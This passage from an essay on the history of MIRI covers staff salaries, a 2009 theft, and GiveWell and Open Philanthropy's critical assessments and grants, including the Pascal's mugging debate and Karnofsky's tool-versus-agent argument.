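Such a critic could have made a stronger case from salaries than from the retirement plan Torres mentioned. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. The 2024 payment was slightly more than MIRI received in donations that year. ProPublica's site lists the figures without a reason for the increase. MIRI had already paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902 in 2021.

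LessWrong members questioned Yudkowsky about his pay when it was under $100,000. One argued that he should accept a lower salary if he thought an extra dollar might save the world. Yudkowsky said in the discussion of *SIAI Fundraising* that the Bay Area was expensive, that he spent about what he earned, and that he was "not saving for retirement". It made headlines fourteen years later when Soares said that he was not saving for retirement either.

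### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that somebody had been stealing from the institute. A month later the institute hired her as chief compliance officer. It reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. Timelines quotes a description of the thief as a contractor, but elsewhere attributes the theft to two former employees.

Michael Vassar, then president, emailed supporters that December to say that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it. Many LessWrong readers seem to have learned of the loss only in April 2011, when the member studying the tax returns found it and wrote "Theft?" in the draft. Readers found an early notice of criminal charges that put the loss at $51,000. No newspaper or magazine feature about the theft has come to light, although reporters covered the Summits every year.

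The theft would have made a more damaging story than the jokes about the Rapture. One LessWrong reader called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation meant to protect humanity had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary danger. Another worried that people who could not guard a bank account could not guard dangerous computer code. A third replied that the institute kept its AI research separate and was far stricter about it.

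The theft is evidence about how well the institute was run, not about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Afterwards, the directors gave themselves online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions at monthly meetings. By 2011 three major donors sat on the board with Vassar and Yudkowsky. The institute chose to press criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter others.

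### GiveWell takes the danger seriously

In mid-2010, when Horgan was calling the movement a cult, Karnofsky wrote a short note for donors, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He was kinder to the idea than most journalists were, believing that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame many people laughed off the subject. But he was harder than they were on the institute, which he did not consider a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

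Readers argued in the comments that extinction would be so terrible that even a tiny reduction in the risk was worth paying for. Karnofsky feared that this was a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an absurdly large reward. If the reward is big enough, multiplying it by almost any probability implies that you should hand over the wallet. Karnofsky found the arguments for giving to the institute so unconvincing that he could not comfortably put its chance of success above any threshold, however low.

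Nick Beckstead, one of the commenters, compared giving to voting. A vote in an American swing state has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't generally consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive, so a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that would save about seven. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly do as much.

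Karnofsky replied that he didn't object to low probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but he said that here he had only a story with no serious evidence behind it. That is a strong reply, since Beckstead's figure of seven lives depends on an estimate that nobody could check. Beckstead's best answer was that refusing to give is also a choice, and could be a big mistake if the true probability is higher than it feels.

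### "Impressive" achievements

Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and published his notes. He told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity, but he doubted that they were the right team. He saw little that was "impressive", by which he meant things that many people attempt and few achieve, such as patents, commercially successful inventions and respected publications. He observed that many distinguished people spoke at the Summit, but few endorsed both the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out.

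The staff answered that they had changed direction several times. Yudkowsky had been developing Flare, a programming language that might have impressed people, before he decided it was the wrong problem. They were trying to publish in academic journals, but worried that releasing general advances in AI would help somebody build a dangerous AI. Karnofsky was not persuaded. He said that if they had rare insight into intelligence, they ought to be able to produce something harmless and useful, such as better speech recognition or translation software, and earn money and prestige.

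They also offered Karnofsky their donors as references. Tallinn had become a supporter after spending several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas and finding none. Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, and the two corresponded that spring. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was on their first call.

Karnofsky asked whether the institute was capable of the work, a question Bailey had failed to ask in Reason in 2007. Bailey's readers would have been surprised to hear, as Karnofsky did, that Vassar's main project at the time was a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet, and that the staff had no immediate plans for more money.

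In May 2012 Karnofsky explained at length on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. His best-known argument distinguished tools from agents. A map program is a tool because it works out a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He suggested that building powerful AI in the same way could avoid much of the danger, and he thought the institute had neglected this possibility. The argument looks weaker now that AI companies sell agents that act for their users. He also thought that the institute's staff overrated their own rationality and had not shown that they could run an effective organisation.

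Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, replied that most of the objections were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. According to Timelines, people later credited him with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. The institute had never responded to a profile with such a frank admission, and its replies to journalists were mostly complaints about their articles.

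### The mathematics under review

Once MIRI had turned to mathematics, assessors could read its papers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, asked its technical advisers and some outside academics to review several of them. It had strong reservations about the work, which it compared to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI strongly disagreed. Open Philanthropy still gave it $500,000, partly because so few people were working on the problem. The two organisations had close ties, as Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell in 2015.

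The reviewers' assessment was much harsher than the press coverage of MIRI's research that year, mainly because there was almost none. The reviewers judged the papers and took no interest in anyone's schooling or manner.

Other outsiders were more favourable. In its appeal for donations that winter, MIRI cited evaluations by Beckstead and three others who considered it a good place to give. One of the three, Ben Hoskin, has given MIRI more than $94,000, so his opinion was sincere but not detached.

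The following year Open Philanthropy awarded the $3.75 million grant. Its investigator was Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging in 2010. Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's research had improved partly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of the logical induction paper. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but it now thought the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. Funding an uncertain project for that reason was much closer to Beckstead's side of the 2010 argument than to Karnofsky's.

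These assessments gave journalists named critics who had studied the institute and accepted its basic premise, something McCullagh and Myers had lacked. But Roose, Ball, Watkins and Torres all left out the mathematics in 2025. Their readers did not learn that reviewers had once compared MIRI's output to a student's, or that one of its papers had later helped it win millions of dollars.
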